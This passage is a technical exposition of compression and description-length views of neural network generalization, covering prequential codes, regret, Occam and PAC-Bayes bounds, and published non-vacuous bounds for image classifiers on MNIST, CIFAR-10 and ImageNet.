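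Their experiments used Pythia, a family of language models with public snapshots from many stages of training. The models tested had 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each snapshot, they rounded the weights to evenly spaced levels and looked for the smallest number of levels that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. They estimated λ separately, by sampling weights near the trained ones and measuring how much higher the average loss was. Snapshots with a larger λ needed more levels. Over selected stretches of training, a straight line fitted the relationship with an R² of 0.98 or more, where 1 is a perfect fit.

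The straight-line fit supports the theory less than it appears to. The theory predicts that λ is proportional to the number of bits per weight, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, but the fit is linear in the number of levels itself. Both λ and the number of levels also rise during training, so almost any other quantity that grows steadily would correlate with them.

The absolute values are much further off. The estimates of λ are in the hundreds, which Urdshals and colleagues list as unrealistic for models of this size. With a tolerance of 0.5, their formula gives λ/d bits per weight, or less than a millionth of a bit for the largest model. That tolerance is also large. If loss is measured in nats, as is usual, 0.5 is about 0.72 bits per token, twelve times the increase in loss when GPTQ compressed OPT-175B to 3 bits per weight.

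Other kinds of compression gave less regular results. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with low-rank products, models with a larger λ were mostly harder to compress, but the relationship levelled off late in training for the largest model. When they removed attention heads, the loss curves were too jagged to compare with λ. The experiments support using λ to compare snapshots of one model, but they don't give a usable count of its bits.

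### Coding the data while the model learns

A prequential code avoids the question of how precisely to write the weights, because the sender never describes them. The name is short for "predictive sequential", and the approach goes back to the statistician Philip Dawid in 1984. In the version for image labels, Bob starts with everything Alice has, including the random seed, except the labels.

The network is untrained at first, so Alice sends a small block of labels at log₂ 10 bits each. She and Bob both train the network on this block and get identical weights. Alice uses the network's predictions to encode the next block, Bob uses the same predictions to decode it, and both retrain on everything sent so far. They repeat this until Bob has every label, then both train on the full set and get the same final network.

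The total cost is

L_preq = Σ −log₂ p(yₖ | xₖ, network trained on earlier labels)

Each term is the loss on an example that the network has not yet trained on. Multiplying the probabilities together gives a probability for the whole sequence of labels, so the sum is a valid code length. L_preq is the area under the curve of this loss plotted against the number of examples already seen. A network that learns from few examples has a short code because its curve falls quickly.

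For example, suppose there are 60,000 labels. The first 100 take 3.32 bits each, the next 900 average 1 bit, the next 9,000 average 0.3 bits, and the last 50,000 average 0.1 bits. The total is about 332 + 900 + 2,700 + 5,000 = 8,932 bits, compared with 199,000 without a model. More than half of the total comes from the last 50,000 labels, where the curve is flattest.

Blier and Ollivier calculated code lengths of this kind for MNIST and for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training examples. They compared them with variational codes and with published results for pruned and rounded networks:

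| Code | MNIST (bits) | CIFAR-10 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels without a model | 199,000 | 166,000 |
| Pruned or rounded weights, before adding the labels | over 400,000 | over 14 million |
| Variational | 22,200 | 89,000 |
| Prequential | 4,100 | 45,300 |

The prequential code takes 0.07 bits per label for MNIST and 0.91 for CIFAR-10. The networks used for these codes classified 99.5% of test images correctly on MNIST and about 93% on CIFAR-10. So networks with far more weights than training examples can compress their labels well, even when the bits for the model are counted.

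Since Bob can rebuild the final weights exactly, the 4,100 bits are also an upper bound on the description length of the exact MNIST network. That bound holds only for a receiver who starts with the same information as Bob and whose computer does the arithmetic exactly as Alice's does. For a million weights and 60,000 examples, the classical formula, (d/2) log₂ n, gives about 7.9 million bits, far more than 4,100. Under the classical assumptions, two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes all have nearly the same length for large n, so the theory gave little reason to expect such a difference.

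Blier and Ollivier were surprised that the variational codes compressed the data so poorly, because variational training minimizes its code length directly and ordinary training does not. The variational code for MNIST, whose length they also give as 24,100 bits, was more than five times as long as the prequential code. For CIFAR-10, it was about twice as long. The networks with the shortest variational codes were small, and the one for CIFAR-10 classified fewer than 70% of test images correctly. In a different MNIST network, with three hidden layers of 200 units, about half of the variational code described the weights.

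Blier and Ollivier suggest several possible causes. Training may not have found the best Q, and independent bell curves may be too crude to approximate the ideal distribution. A variational code is longer than the exact Bayesian code for the same prior by KL(Q‖Bayesian posterior), where the posterior is the distribution Bayes' rule gives after seeing the labels. Nobody can compute that posterior exactly for a network of useful size, so the extra length is unknown. The exact Bayesian code might also be longer than the prequential one. Blier and Ollivier doubt that the prior was the cause, since they tried several and got similar results.

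Prequential codes also have a weakness, because every early mistake stays in the total. A large network can overfit the first few examples and predict the next ones badly. On CIFAR-10, the best network predicted better than uniform guessing after 1,000 examples, but its cumulative code stayed longer than the uniform code until 5,000. Alice and Bob can shorten the code by starting with a simpler model and switching to the large one later. The training procedure also affects the code's length. The same type of network gave a longer code when Blier and Ollivier trained it without randomly altered copies of the images and without normalizing the signals between layers.

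### How much of the code belongs to the model?

A prequential code describes the labels and the model together, so it is long whenever the labels are hard to predict. If the labels are a million tosses of a fair coin, the best possible prediction is always 50% and each toss takes one bit. The code is then a million bits long even if the network learns nothing. The same is true of text to a lesser degree. If a language model trains on a billion tokens and predicts them at an average of 3.3 bits each during training, the code is 3.3 billion bits long. If the finished model still needs 3 bits for a new token, most of that length came from the unpredictability of the text.

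To estimate the model's share, one subtracts what the data would cost if Bob already had the final model. There are two ways to do this, and they can give very different answers. The regret subtracts the cost of the training labels under the final model, which is its total training loss. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the cost of an equal number of new examples instead:

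excess description length = L_preq − n × (test loss of the final model)

In the example with 60,000 labels, suppose the final network has a training loss of 0.01 bits and a test loss of 0.08 bits per label. The regret is 8,932 − 600 = 8,332 bits, while the excess description length is 8,932 − 4,800 = 4,132 bits. The difference of 4,200 bits equals the number of examples times the generalization gap. Regret includes whatever the network has memorized about its training labels, and excess description length leaves it out.

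A network that memorizes a million coin tosses has a training loss near zero, so nearly the whole code counts as regret. But its test loss is still at least one bit per toss, and Donoway and colleagues show that the expected excess is zero for a network that keeps predicting 50%. More generally, they prove that the expected excess is never negative if no training step is expected to raise the loss on new data. Training far past the point of overfitting can violate that condition.

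Donoway and colleagues developed the measure to study fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a particular task. They wanted to distinguish bringing out an ability the model already has from teaching it a new one. This requires separating learning a skill from learning the form of an answer. A model that must begin every reply with "The answer is" learns the phrase within a few examples, which produces an early burst of excess bits, so they recommend counting only the part of the reply that contains the answer. The measure also gives little weight to rare cases, because a rule that saves one bit on 1% of inputs improves the average loss by only 0.01 bits per example.

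Neither subtraction isolates the information in the final weights, because both depend on how fast the network learned. Suppose a slower training procedure left the loss at 3.32 bits for the first 10,000 of the 60,000 labels but produced the same final network. Both shares would rise by about 29,000 bits. Donoway and colleagues regard this dependence as a strength, since training procedures differ in how well they use data. The dependence is reasonable in a measure of learning, but it makes the excess a poor measure of a finished network. Also, neither share is the length of a message from which Bob could recover the network. Requential coding, the method of Qiu and colleagues, provides such a message.

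### What the regret can prove

Yang and colleagues give the regret a more precise meaning. If the training images are fixed and the same training procedure is run on repeated draws of the labels, the final weights follow a distribution, which defines a code for weights. They prove that, under one main condition, the expected regret is at least the expected length of the final weights in this code. If the procedure also involves randomness that Alice and Bob have not fixed, the bits-back argument applies and the bits that Bob recovers do not count.

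The condition requires the trained network to give its actual training labels a probability at least as large as the probability that those were the labels, given that training produced these weights. Yang and colleagues expect this to hold when the network fits its labels almost perfectly and many different sets of labels would have led to the same weights. They acknowledge that one cannot check it directly for a deep network.

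The condition seems unlikely to hold for ordinary training with a fixed seed. In a network with millions of high-precision weights, changing a single label usually changes at least a few digits of the result. The weights then identify the labels exactly, so the second probability is 1 and the condition fails unless the network assigns probability 1 to every training label. This matters little for a network that fits its labels well. Weights cannot carry more information about the labels than the labels contain, so on average the full prequential length is an upper bound even without the condition. Regret differs from that length only by the total training loss, which is small for such a network.

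Yang and colleagues also derive a bound on the number of errors in a fixed, finite test set. The bound rules out results that would be too unlikely if the examples had been split at random into training and test sets. But the code in their proof must also specify the split. With m training examples and n test examples, there are C(m + n, m) possible splits, and specifying one of them lowers the cut-off for "too unlikely" below 1/C(m + n, m). Even the worst possible result, an error on every test example, has at least that probability. The bound therefore never rules it out, however small the regret, so it is vacuous.

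Their experiments are more informative. They trained 540 image classifiers on samples of 15,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, varying the depth, the batch size and the penalty on large weights. Among networks with training accuracy above 85%, the correlation between regret and the generalization gap was 0.92, whether they measured the gap in loss or in errors. An earlier estimate of the information in the weights had correlations of only 0.25 and 0.08. For 99 networks on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the correlations were again above 0.9. Three of those networks fitted the training data so badly that their regret was negative, and a negative number cannot be an upper bound on a code length.

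Part of this correlation is built into the definition. Dividing the regret by the number of examples gives

regret per example = (average online loss − test loss) + (test loss − training loss)

and the second bracket is the generalization gap itself. The online loss is also a kind of test loss, because the network predicts each block before training on it. In these experiments the last block contained about an eighth of the data, so its loss is close to the test loss of a nearly finished network. Regret is therefore a useful way to estimate the gap without setting aside a test set, but its correlation with the gap is weak evidence that short descriptions cause networks to generalize.

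## Why does a short code limit the gap between training and test error?

There is a proof that one kind of short description keeps the generalization gap small, which the correlation between regret and the gap does not establish. If people agree on a prefix code for networks before seeing any training examples, then with high probability every network with a short codeword has a small gap. This is because few networks can have short codewords, so it is unlikely that any of them fits the examples by luck. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) identifies this with Occam's razor, the principle that a simple explanation is less likely to fit by accident.

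### From one model to every model

Take a single model h that someone picked before seeing any examples, and a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Let R(h) be the model's expected loss on new data and R̂(h) its average loss on n independent examples. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the examples make the model look much better than it is:

P[R(h) ≥ R̂(h) + t] ≤ exp(−2nt²)

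With n = 60,000, the right-hand side is 0.05 when t is 0.005. A test on 60,000 examples therefore has at most a 5% chance of understating the model's error rate by more than half a percentage point.

Training breaks this argument because it uses the examples to pick the model. Suppose that 2^20 models, about a million, each predict 20 yes-or-no labels by tossing a fair coin. Any one of them has a 2^(−20) chance of getting all 20 right, but on average one of the million will do so. If training picks that model, the training error is zero, although the error on new labels is 50%. Specifying which model was picked takes 20 bits, as many as writing down the labels.

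The solution is to make the inequality hold for all the models at once. Let δ be the total probability of failure that one will accept, such as 0.05. The prefix code gives each model a codeword of L(h) bits, and each model gets a share 2^(−L(h)) of δ. Setting exp(−2nt²) equal to 2^(−L(h))δ and solving for t gives a separate margin for each model:

t(h) = √[(L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

A model with a long codeword gets a tiny share of δ and so needs a wide margin. The probability that at least one model exceeds its margin is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, a step called the union bound. By Kraft's inequality, that sum is

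Σ 2^(−L(h)) δ ≤ δ

So with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training examples, every model in the code satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

This is the Occam bound. It holds for all the models at once, so it holds for whichever one training finds, by whatever method. The proof follows *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025), which writes the shares as a general distribution P(h). If all M models have equal shares, the term L ln 2 becomes ln M, which *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) attributes to having to learn which of the M models is best.

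### How short is short enough?

With n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, a code of 1,000 bits limits the gap to about 0.08, and a code of 10,000 bits limits it to about 0.24. For 1,000,000 bits the formula gives 2.4, which is vacuous because the gap cannot exceed 1 when the loss is between 0 and 1.

The limit on the gap is small only when the code is short relative to the number of training examples. Apart from the small δ term, the limit is 0.59 × √(L/n), so a limit of 0.1 requires about 35 examples for every bit of code. A network with a million weights at 32 bits each would need over a billion examples. The choice of δ matters much less, since lowering it from 0.05 to one in a million has the same effect as adding 16 bits to the code.

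The probability 1 − δ describes the procedure before anyone draws the examples. In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg (2026) cautions against reading it as a probability about one particular network whose training error is already known. Sterkenburg accepts that such guarantees justify a method, but applying the probability to a particular network takes a further step of reasoning.

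Hoeffding's inequality is also pessimistic about accurate models. Its margin allows for an error rate near 50%, where chance variation between samples is greatest. If a model's true error rate is ε, the chance that it makes no mistakes on n examples is (1 − ε)^n. Repeating the argument with this probability shows that every model with zero training error has a true error of at most

1 − exp[−(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n]

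For a network with no training errors, this gives 1.2% at 1,000 bits and 10.9% at 10,000 bits, compared with 7.6% and 24% from the Occam bound above.

### Spreading the bet over many models

The union bound adds up failure probabilities as if the failures never overlapped. Two networks that differ only in the last digit of one weight will almost always fail on the same samples, but the Occam bound still gives each its own share of δ. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid some of this waste by covering a whole distribution of models at once. *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* (van Erven, 2014) explains one family of them as a continuous version of the union bound.

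As in the variational code, one fixes the prior P before seeing the data and chooses Q afterwards. Researchers call Q the posterior, although it doesn't have to come from Bayes' rule. David McAllester's bound of 1999, in the form given by Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, holds for every Q at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

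E_Q[R(h)] ≤ E_Q[R̂(h)] + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1)]

E_Q is the average over models drawn from Q. The KL term uses natural logarithms, so each bit counts as ln 2, or about 0.69. By the bits-back argument, the KL term is the net code length for sending a model drawn from Q.

The weight from the previous section, with a posterior mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, took 21.5 bits to send on a very fine grid but only 2.8 bits net. For 10,000 such weights and 60,000 examples, the fine grid limits the gap to 1.1, which is vacuous, while the PAC-Bayes bound limits it to 0.40. Most of this improvement comes from not sending useless digits, and coarse rounding achieves nearly as much. On a grid with a spacing of 0.35, where rounding errors are about as large as the noise, each weight takes about 3 bits.

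A single coded model is the special case where Q puts all its probability on one h. The KL divergence is then ln(1/P(h)), and with P(h) = 2^(−L(h)) this is L(h) ln 2, the same term as in the Occam bound. McAllester's bound is slightly weaker in this case. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, its extra terms loosen the bound as much as adding about 19 bits to the code would. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) shows that a sharper PAC-Bayes bound is also looser than the matching Occam bound for a single model. At this sample size, the difference is equivalent to about 9 bits of code.

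Olivier Catoni's bound of 2007 is considerably tighter for networks with few training errors. For a 0-or-1 loss and a number γ > 0 fixed in advance, it is

E_Q[R(h)] ≤ {1 − exp[−γ E_Q[R̂(h)] − (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / n]} / (1 − e^(−γ))

With no training errors and a very large γ, this becomes the zero-error formula above. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) use a slightly looser version that lets them choose γ after seeing the data. The table applies that version, with δ = 0.05, to a coded network that gets 1% of its 60,000 training examples wrong.

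| Code length (bits) | Bits per example | Test error, Occam bound | Test error, Catoni's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.017 | 8.6% | 3.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.17 | 25% | 14% |
| 100,000 | 1.7 | 77% | 71% |
| 1,000,000 | 17 | 241% | nearly 100% |

Catoni's bound never exceeds 100% here, but for a million-bit code it is vacuous because it is higher than the 90% error rate of random guessing among ten digits.

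### A prior that favours short programs

Since code lengths and probabilities correspond, choosing a prior amounts to choosing a code. A code for sparse networks assigns long codewords to networks that are repetitive but not sparse, and the reverse is also true. To avoid betting on one kind of regularity, Lotfi and colleagues use the universal prior, an idea that goes back to Ray Solomonoff in 1964:

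P(h) = 2^(−K(h)) / Z

Here K(h) is the Kolmogorov complexity of h, counting only programs that mark their own end, and Z is a constant no greater than one. Any regularity that makes it possible to describe the network with a shorter program raises the network's prior probability.

The bound still holds if a larger number replaces K(h), though it becomes looser. Wilson therefore uses the size of the network's stored file plus a constant for the decoder.

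The length L of an ordinary file needs a small correction, because the file may not mark its own end. There are 2^L strings of length L, so giving each a share 2^(−L) of δ would use up all of δ on a single length. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) adds 2 log₂ L + 1 bits to correct for this, which is about 28 bits for a file of 10,000 bits. Zhou and colleagues instead treat all lengths up to 2^72 bits as equally likely, which adds 72 bits. If the length is known in advance, as with a fixed number of weights at a fixed precision, no correction is necessary.

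The decoder can matter more. Wilson argues that the choice of programming language is unimportant, because a translator between languages would typically take kilobytes while datasets can take terabytes. This argument is weaker for small datasets. With 60,000 examples, one extra kilobyte of code alone would give a limit of 0.22 on the gap. To avoid counting the decoder's length, researchers fix the decoder and the network's architecture beforehand and define the prior relative to them.

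### Paying for choices made after seeing the data

The proof allots the shares of δ before the training examples are drawn, so the code must be fixed by then. If people could design the code after training, they could give the trained network the codeword "1", and the formula would limit the gap to about 0.006 even for a network that had memorized random labels.

Researchers can still tune a network on its training data if the codeword records the settings they chose. Lotfi and colleagues give the example of trying two learning rates, two subspace sizes (the number of directions in which training may move the weights) and two numbers of rounding levels. That makes eight combinations, so recording the choice takes 3 bits. The settings for their main experiments have 720 combinations, so recording that choice takes just under 10 bits.

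A random seed fixed in advance adds nothing to the code length. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes that one can treat any randomness independent of the data as part of a fixed decoder. But picking the best of 1,024 seeds adds 10 bits. Similarly, choosing one of eight bit widths for a whole network adds 3 bits, while choosing one separately for each of 10,000 weights adds 30,000.

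Some choices, such as the architecture, are easy to overlook. Researchers have spent years developing architectures on the same few image collections, so an architecture is rarely independent of the training data. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* suggests how to count such choices. It studies AI agents that do machine-learning research and check their models against a validation set, which contains examples held back from training. If the agent receives only 100 yes-or-no answers from those examples, there are at most 2^100 possible sequences of answers, so its final model takes at most 100 bits to specify. By the same reasoning, an architecture that emerged from 1,000 yes-or-no comparisons on the MNIST training images adds at most 1,000 bits. For a network with a 1,000-bit code, that would raise the limit on the gap from 0.08 to 0.11.

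The Occam bound requires a code that doesn't depend on the training sample, which includes the inputs as well as the labels. The prequential code for MNIST doesn't qualify, because Bob needs the training images to decode it. If it did, its 4,100 bits would limit the gap to 0.15. With the images fixed, the proof covers only new labels for the same images. For the same reason, Yang and colleagues had to count the bits needed to specify the split between training and test examples, which made their bound vacuous.

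The bound remains valid if the prior is learned from some of the examples, as long as the bound is computed on the rest and n counts only those. Suppose someone trains a network on 50,000 examples and makes it the only model in the prior. The network's codeword then has zero length, and the other 10,000 examples give a limit of 0.012 on the gap. This is an ordinary test on held-out data. Lotfi and colleagues argue that bounds with learned priors do not explain the learning that went into the prior, so they favour priors chosen without the training data.

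### Independent examples, bounded losses and the right network

Hoeffding's inequality requires independent examples. If a set of 60,000 photographs contained 6,000 different ones, each appearing ten times, the correct n would be 6,000, and a 1,000-bit code would limit the gap to 0.24 instead of 0.08. The words in a document also depend on each other, so bounds that count individual tokens need a different proof. The bound also requires new data to come from the same source as the training data. Sterkenburg reports that Grünwald thinks these assumptions may be quite realistic in some situations, while Glenn Shafer is more sceptical.

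The loss must also have a known upper limit, but the usual training loss has none because it is a negative logarithm. Suppose a network gives the right answer a probability of 2^(−1,000,000) on one input in a million. These inputs add one bit to its expected loss, but there is a 94% chance that none of them appears among 60,000 training examples. If none appears, they don't affect the training loss, so no bound based on that loss alone can account for the extra bit.

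McAllester (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound*, suggests replacing any loss above a chosen threshold with the threshold itself. Another solution is to mix the network's prediction with a small share of a uniform guess. With ten classes, a mix of 99% prediction and 1% uniform guess gives every class a probability of at least 0.001, so the loss never exceeds about 10 bits. The limit on the gap is proportional to the loss's range, and with this range it is about 0.76 bits per label for a 1,000-bit code.

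The guarantee covers the compressed network that the receiver decodes. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, extend it to the original network by measuring how often the two disagree. When the two give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the original's error rate is at most the compressed network's error rate plus the rate of disagreement. Estimating the rate of disagreement requires new inputs but no labels. For example, if the compressed network's error is at most 8.6% and the two disagree on 2% of 10,000 new images, the allowance for sampling error, from Hoeffding's inequality, is 1.2 percentage points, and the original network's error is at most 11.8%. If each of the two bounds, on error and on disagreement, has a 5% chance of failure, the combined guarantee holds with a probability of at least 90%.

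### What the bound does not assume

The proof does not use the rule that generated the labels, so that rule does not have to be simple. McAllester emphasizes that PAC-Bayes theory assumes no relationship between the prior over models and the distribution of the data. If the true rule is complicated, networks with short codewords will usually have high training and test errors. In the extreme case, the labels are 60,000 coin tosses. Every network is then useless, with a true error of 50%, but the gap is still small because, with 95% probability, no network with a 1,000-bit codeword has a training error below 42%.

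The proof does not require the networks with short codewords to be simple in any ordinary sense. Before seeing the data, someone could assign the codeword "0" to a network with a million arbitrary weights. If that network then fit the data, its guarantee would be as strong as that of a straight line that fit equally well and had a one-bit codeword. The guarantee holds because only a few models can have short codewords, so it is unlikely that any of them fits the training data much better than new data by luck.

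This limits how far the bound supports Occam's razor. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) similarly points out that the theorem Blumer and colleagues published in 1987 as "Occam's Razor" does not show that one should prefer the simpler of two hypotheses that fit the data equally well. Sterkenburg defends the more modest principle that people who want training error to be a reliable guide to error on new data must give up some fit for simplicity, whether or not the truth is simple. The Occam bound supports this principle, but only if "simple" means having a short codeword in a code fixed beforehand.

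A long code does not imply a large gap between training and test error. Networks that memorize random labels do need long codes. Lotfi and colleagues show that, with 95% probability, a network that reproduces random labels with certainty has a description at most about six bits shorter than the labels. For 60,000 random digits, that is about 199,000 bits, which makes the Occam bound vacuous. But a network can also have a long code without memorizing anything. Suppose we add random digits to a million weights of a network with a 1,000-bit code, too far after the decimal point to change any of its answers. A code for the exact weights now needs millions of bits, and the limit on the gap rises from 0.08 to a vacuous value, although the test error stays the same.

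## How tight are the bounds for image classifiers?

Before 2017, nobody seems to have computed a non-vacuous bound for a network with many more weights than training examples. By 2022, the best bound for MNIST digits from a code fixed in advance was an error rate of 11.6%, while good networks get about 0.5% of new digits wrong. On harder images, the bounds are much further from the real error rates.

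### Noise instead of precision

In 2001, Langford and Caruana applied a PAC-Bayes bound to small neural networks in *(Not) Bounding the True Error*. They measured how far each weight could move before the training error rose by about one percentage point, and used these distances to set the noise on each weight. Their bound was about ten times better than the best bounds for networks without noise. But the networks had only two hidden units, and the method doesn't scale to large networks, where moving any one weight often changes nothing, even if moving thousands together would ruin the predictions.

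In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) trained a network in the usual way, then used gradient descent to adjust all the weights and noise levels together to minimize a version of the PAC-Bayes bound. They centred the prior on the random initial weights instead of zero, so a weight that had barely moved in training added few bits.

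The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with 55,000 training images. For a network with 471,000 weights, the KL term was about 7,400 bits, or about one bit for every 63 weights. The bound on the noisy network's error was 16.1%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The noisy network's test error was 3.4%, and the original network's was 1.8%. A network with about five times as many weights (2.4 million) had a KL term only 1.7 times as large (about 12,300 bits) and a bound of 22.3%.

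The guarantee covers a network that draws new random weights for every prediction, which is not how people use networks. By 2021, María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had refined the approach to give an error bound of 21.7% on all ten MNIST digits. On the harder images of CIFAR-10, the bound was about 90%, which is the error rate of random guessing.

### Why a layer can tolerate rough storage

In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (2018), Arora, Ge and colleagues looked for a property of trained networks that would make them compressible. They added random noise to the input of one layer of VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The noise had a tenth of the input's magnitude and shrank rapidly as it passed through the later layers. If later layers damp this kind of error, a rough copy of each layer should be good enough.

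Their compression method produces errors of this kind. The sender and receiver use a shared seed to generate k random matrices M₁, …, M_k, each the same shape as the layer's weight matrix A and filled with +1s and −1s. For each M_j, the sender adds up the entries of A with the signs given by M_j and transmits the total, written ⟨A, M_j⟩. The receiver computes

Â = (1/k) Σ ⟨A, M_j⟩ M_j

In each term, an entry of A has its sign applied twice to its own contribution, which leaves that contribution unchanged. The other entries contribute with random signs and tend to cancel. The average of many terms is therefore close to A, and the remaining error behaves like random noise. The number of terms needed depends mainly on the required accuracy, not on the size of the matrix. Halving the error takes four times as many terms.

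The accuracy a layer needs depends on what Arora and colleagues call its cushion. This is the largest number μ for which

‖Ax‖ ≥ μ ‖A‖_F ‖x‖

holds for every training input x to the layer, where ‖A‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A large cushion means that the layer passes on its real inputs much more strongly than it passes on random noise. The count of transmitted numbers is proportional to 1/μ², multiplied by a similar factor for the layers above.

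Arora and colleagues' compression reduced one late layer of VGG-19 from 2.36 million weights to about 22,700 numbers, less than 1%. Early layers compressed badly, and one with 590,000 weights needed 3.46 million numbers, nearly six times as many. The seven layers with listed results need 4.2 million numbers in total. Storing the two worst layers uncompressed would lower this to about 830,000, but that is still far more than the 50,000 training images, so the bound would remain vacuous. These counts also omit constants and factors that depend on depth. In the version for fully connected networks, these include 72 times the square of the depth, which is about 26,000 for 19 layers.

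The result was still a large improvement on earlier bounds based on the sizes of the weights, the best of which came to about 10^15 by the same rough calculation. Arora and colleagues had found a measurable property that makes compression possible, but they had not obtained a numerically useful bound.

### Measuring a real file

Zhou and colleagues measured description length more directly, by compressing a network with standard tools and checking the file size. They pruned the network, replaced the remaining weights with a few shared values, and encoded the positions of those weights. They then used the length of this code in Catoni's bound.

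They then reduced the length by accounting for noise in the surviving weights. They made the posterior a bell curve around each stored value and built the prior from bell curves around all the networks the code could describe. Where neighbouring curves overlap, the KL term is smaller than the file's length, for the same reason that Bob recovers bits in the bits-back argument.

The MNIST experiment used a version of LeNet-5 with 431,000 weights. LeNet-5 is an early convolutional network, meaning it applies the same small filters at every position in an image. Pruning removed 98.5% of the weights, and the remaining weights took 4 bits each. The file was 8.1 kilobytes, and the noise allowance reduced this to 6.23 kilobytes. At 8,192 bits per kilobyte, that is about 0.85 bits for each training image. The bound on the error rate was 46%.

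The same method gave the first non-vacuous guarantee for ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Zhou and colleagues used MobileNet, a network designed for phones, and pruned two thirds of its weights. The code took 452 kilobytes, or 350 after the noise allowance. The noisy network classified 65% of the training photographs correctly. Its error on new photographs was guaranteed to be at most 96.5%. For comparison, the pruned network's error on the validation photographs was about 40%, and random guessing would give 99.9%. With five guesses allowed per photograph, the error was guaranteed to be at most 89%.

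A guarantee of at most 96.5% error has no practical use, but it shows that the network learned something that carries over to new photographs. Using a small network was essential. Deep Compression's 6.9-megabyte AlexNet takes about 46 bits per training photograph, which makes the bound vacuous. Zhou and colleagues estimated that an ImageNet network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy would have to compress to around 30 kilobytes for the bound to be sharp.

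### Sending coordinates instead of weights

Lotfi and colleagues shortened the codes much further by restricting training from the start. A shared seed generates the initial weights θ₀ and a random matrix P with D rows and d columns, where D is the number of weights and d is much smaller. Training may adjust only the d numbers in w, and the weights are

θ = θ₀ + Pw

If d were 1, training could only move the weights along one random line. With d = 1,000, it can combine 1,000 random directions. Every weight can still change, but the receiver needs only the 1,000 coordinates to rebuild them all. Lotfi and colleagues built P from smaller random matrices because a full one would be too slow for large networks.

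The next step is to round the coordinates to L shared values. Rounding blocks gradient descent, since a tiny change in a coordinate usually leaves its rounded value the same. Lotfi and colleagues therefore rounded the coordinates when computing predictions but ignored the rounding when computing updates. They trained the shared values at the same time, so that both the coordinates and the values could adapt to the loss of precision.

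Arithmetic coding then gives common values shorter codes. If H is the entropy of the rounded coordinates in bits, the message takes about

d·H + L(16 + log₂ d) + 2 bits

The second term covers a 16-bit number for each shared value and a count of how often that value occurs. The code must also record which learning rate, dimension and number of values the search selected.

The best MNIST bound, 11.6%, came from LeNet-5 with 1,000 coordinates and seven shared values. The coordinates take at most 2,808 bits, the table of values and counts takes 182, the settings take about 10, and the message length takes about 23. The total is roughly 3,000 bits, close to the 0.38 kilobytes that Lotfi and colleagues report.

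| Study | Network and data | Code length or KL (kilobytes) | Bound on error | Random guessing | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | 471,000 weights, MNIST in two classes | 0.9 | 16.1% | 50% | 3.4% |
| Zhou and colleagues | LeNet-5, MNIST | 6.23 | 46% | 90% | not reported |
| Zhou and colleagues | MobileNet, ImageNet | 350 | 96.5% | 99.9% | about 40% |
| Lotfi and colleagues | LeNet-5, MNIST | 0.38 | 11.6% | 90% | not reported |
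| Lotfi and colleagues | small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 1.2 | 58.2% | 90% | not reported |
| Lotfi and colleagues | MobileViT, ImageNet | 46.3 | 93.5% | 99.9% | not reported |

The text of the paper gives the last bound as 94.1%, though its tables give 93.5%.

Most of the improvement on MNIST came from the random directions. When Lotfi and colleagues used pruning instead and kept the rest of their method, the code took 6.5 kilobytes and the bound was 47.9%, almost the same as Zhou and colleagues' result. On CIFAR-10, they could prune only about half the weights before accuracy dropped significantly. The code then took 57.8 kilobytes, and the bound was vacuous. Pruning requires storing a list of which weights were kept, whereas the random directions can be regenerated from the seed.

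Lotfi and colleagues don't report how well the compressed networks perform on test images, but one can estimate their training errors by working backwards from the code lengths and Catoni's bound. By this estimate, the MNIST network gets about 4% of its training images wrong, the CIFAR-10 network about a third, and the ImageNet network nearly three quarters. Much of the 58.2% bound for CIFAR-10 therefore reflects the network's inaccuracy rather than looseness in the bound. The ImageNet result also looks less impressive, because although the code is about an eighth as long as the one for MobileNet, the network is far less accurate and the guarantee improved by only three percentage points.

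### Better starting points and built-in symmetry

The initial weights θ₀ can come from a network trained on a different dataset instead of being random, because the bound only requires the sender and receiver to fix them without using the new training data. Starting from weights trained on ImageNet lowered the bound from 58.2% to 35.1% for CIFAR-10 and from 94.6% to 81.3% for CIFAR-100. For MNIST, starting from a network trained on photographs of house numbers lowered the bound from 11.6% to 9.0%.

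With pretraining, the CIFAR-10 code shrank only from 1.2 to 1.0 kilobytes. Working backwards again, we can infer that the training error fell from about a third to about 14%. Pretraining therefore helped mostly by letting the network fit the images better with a similar number of bits. The pretrained network was also larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting weights. The guarantee also accounts only for what the network learned from CIFAR-10, not for the pretraining that gave it useful starting weights.

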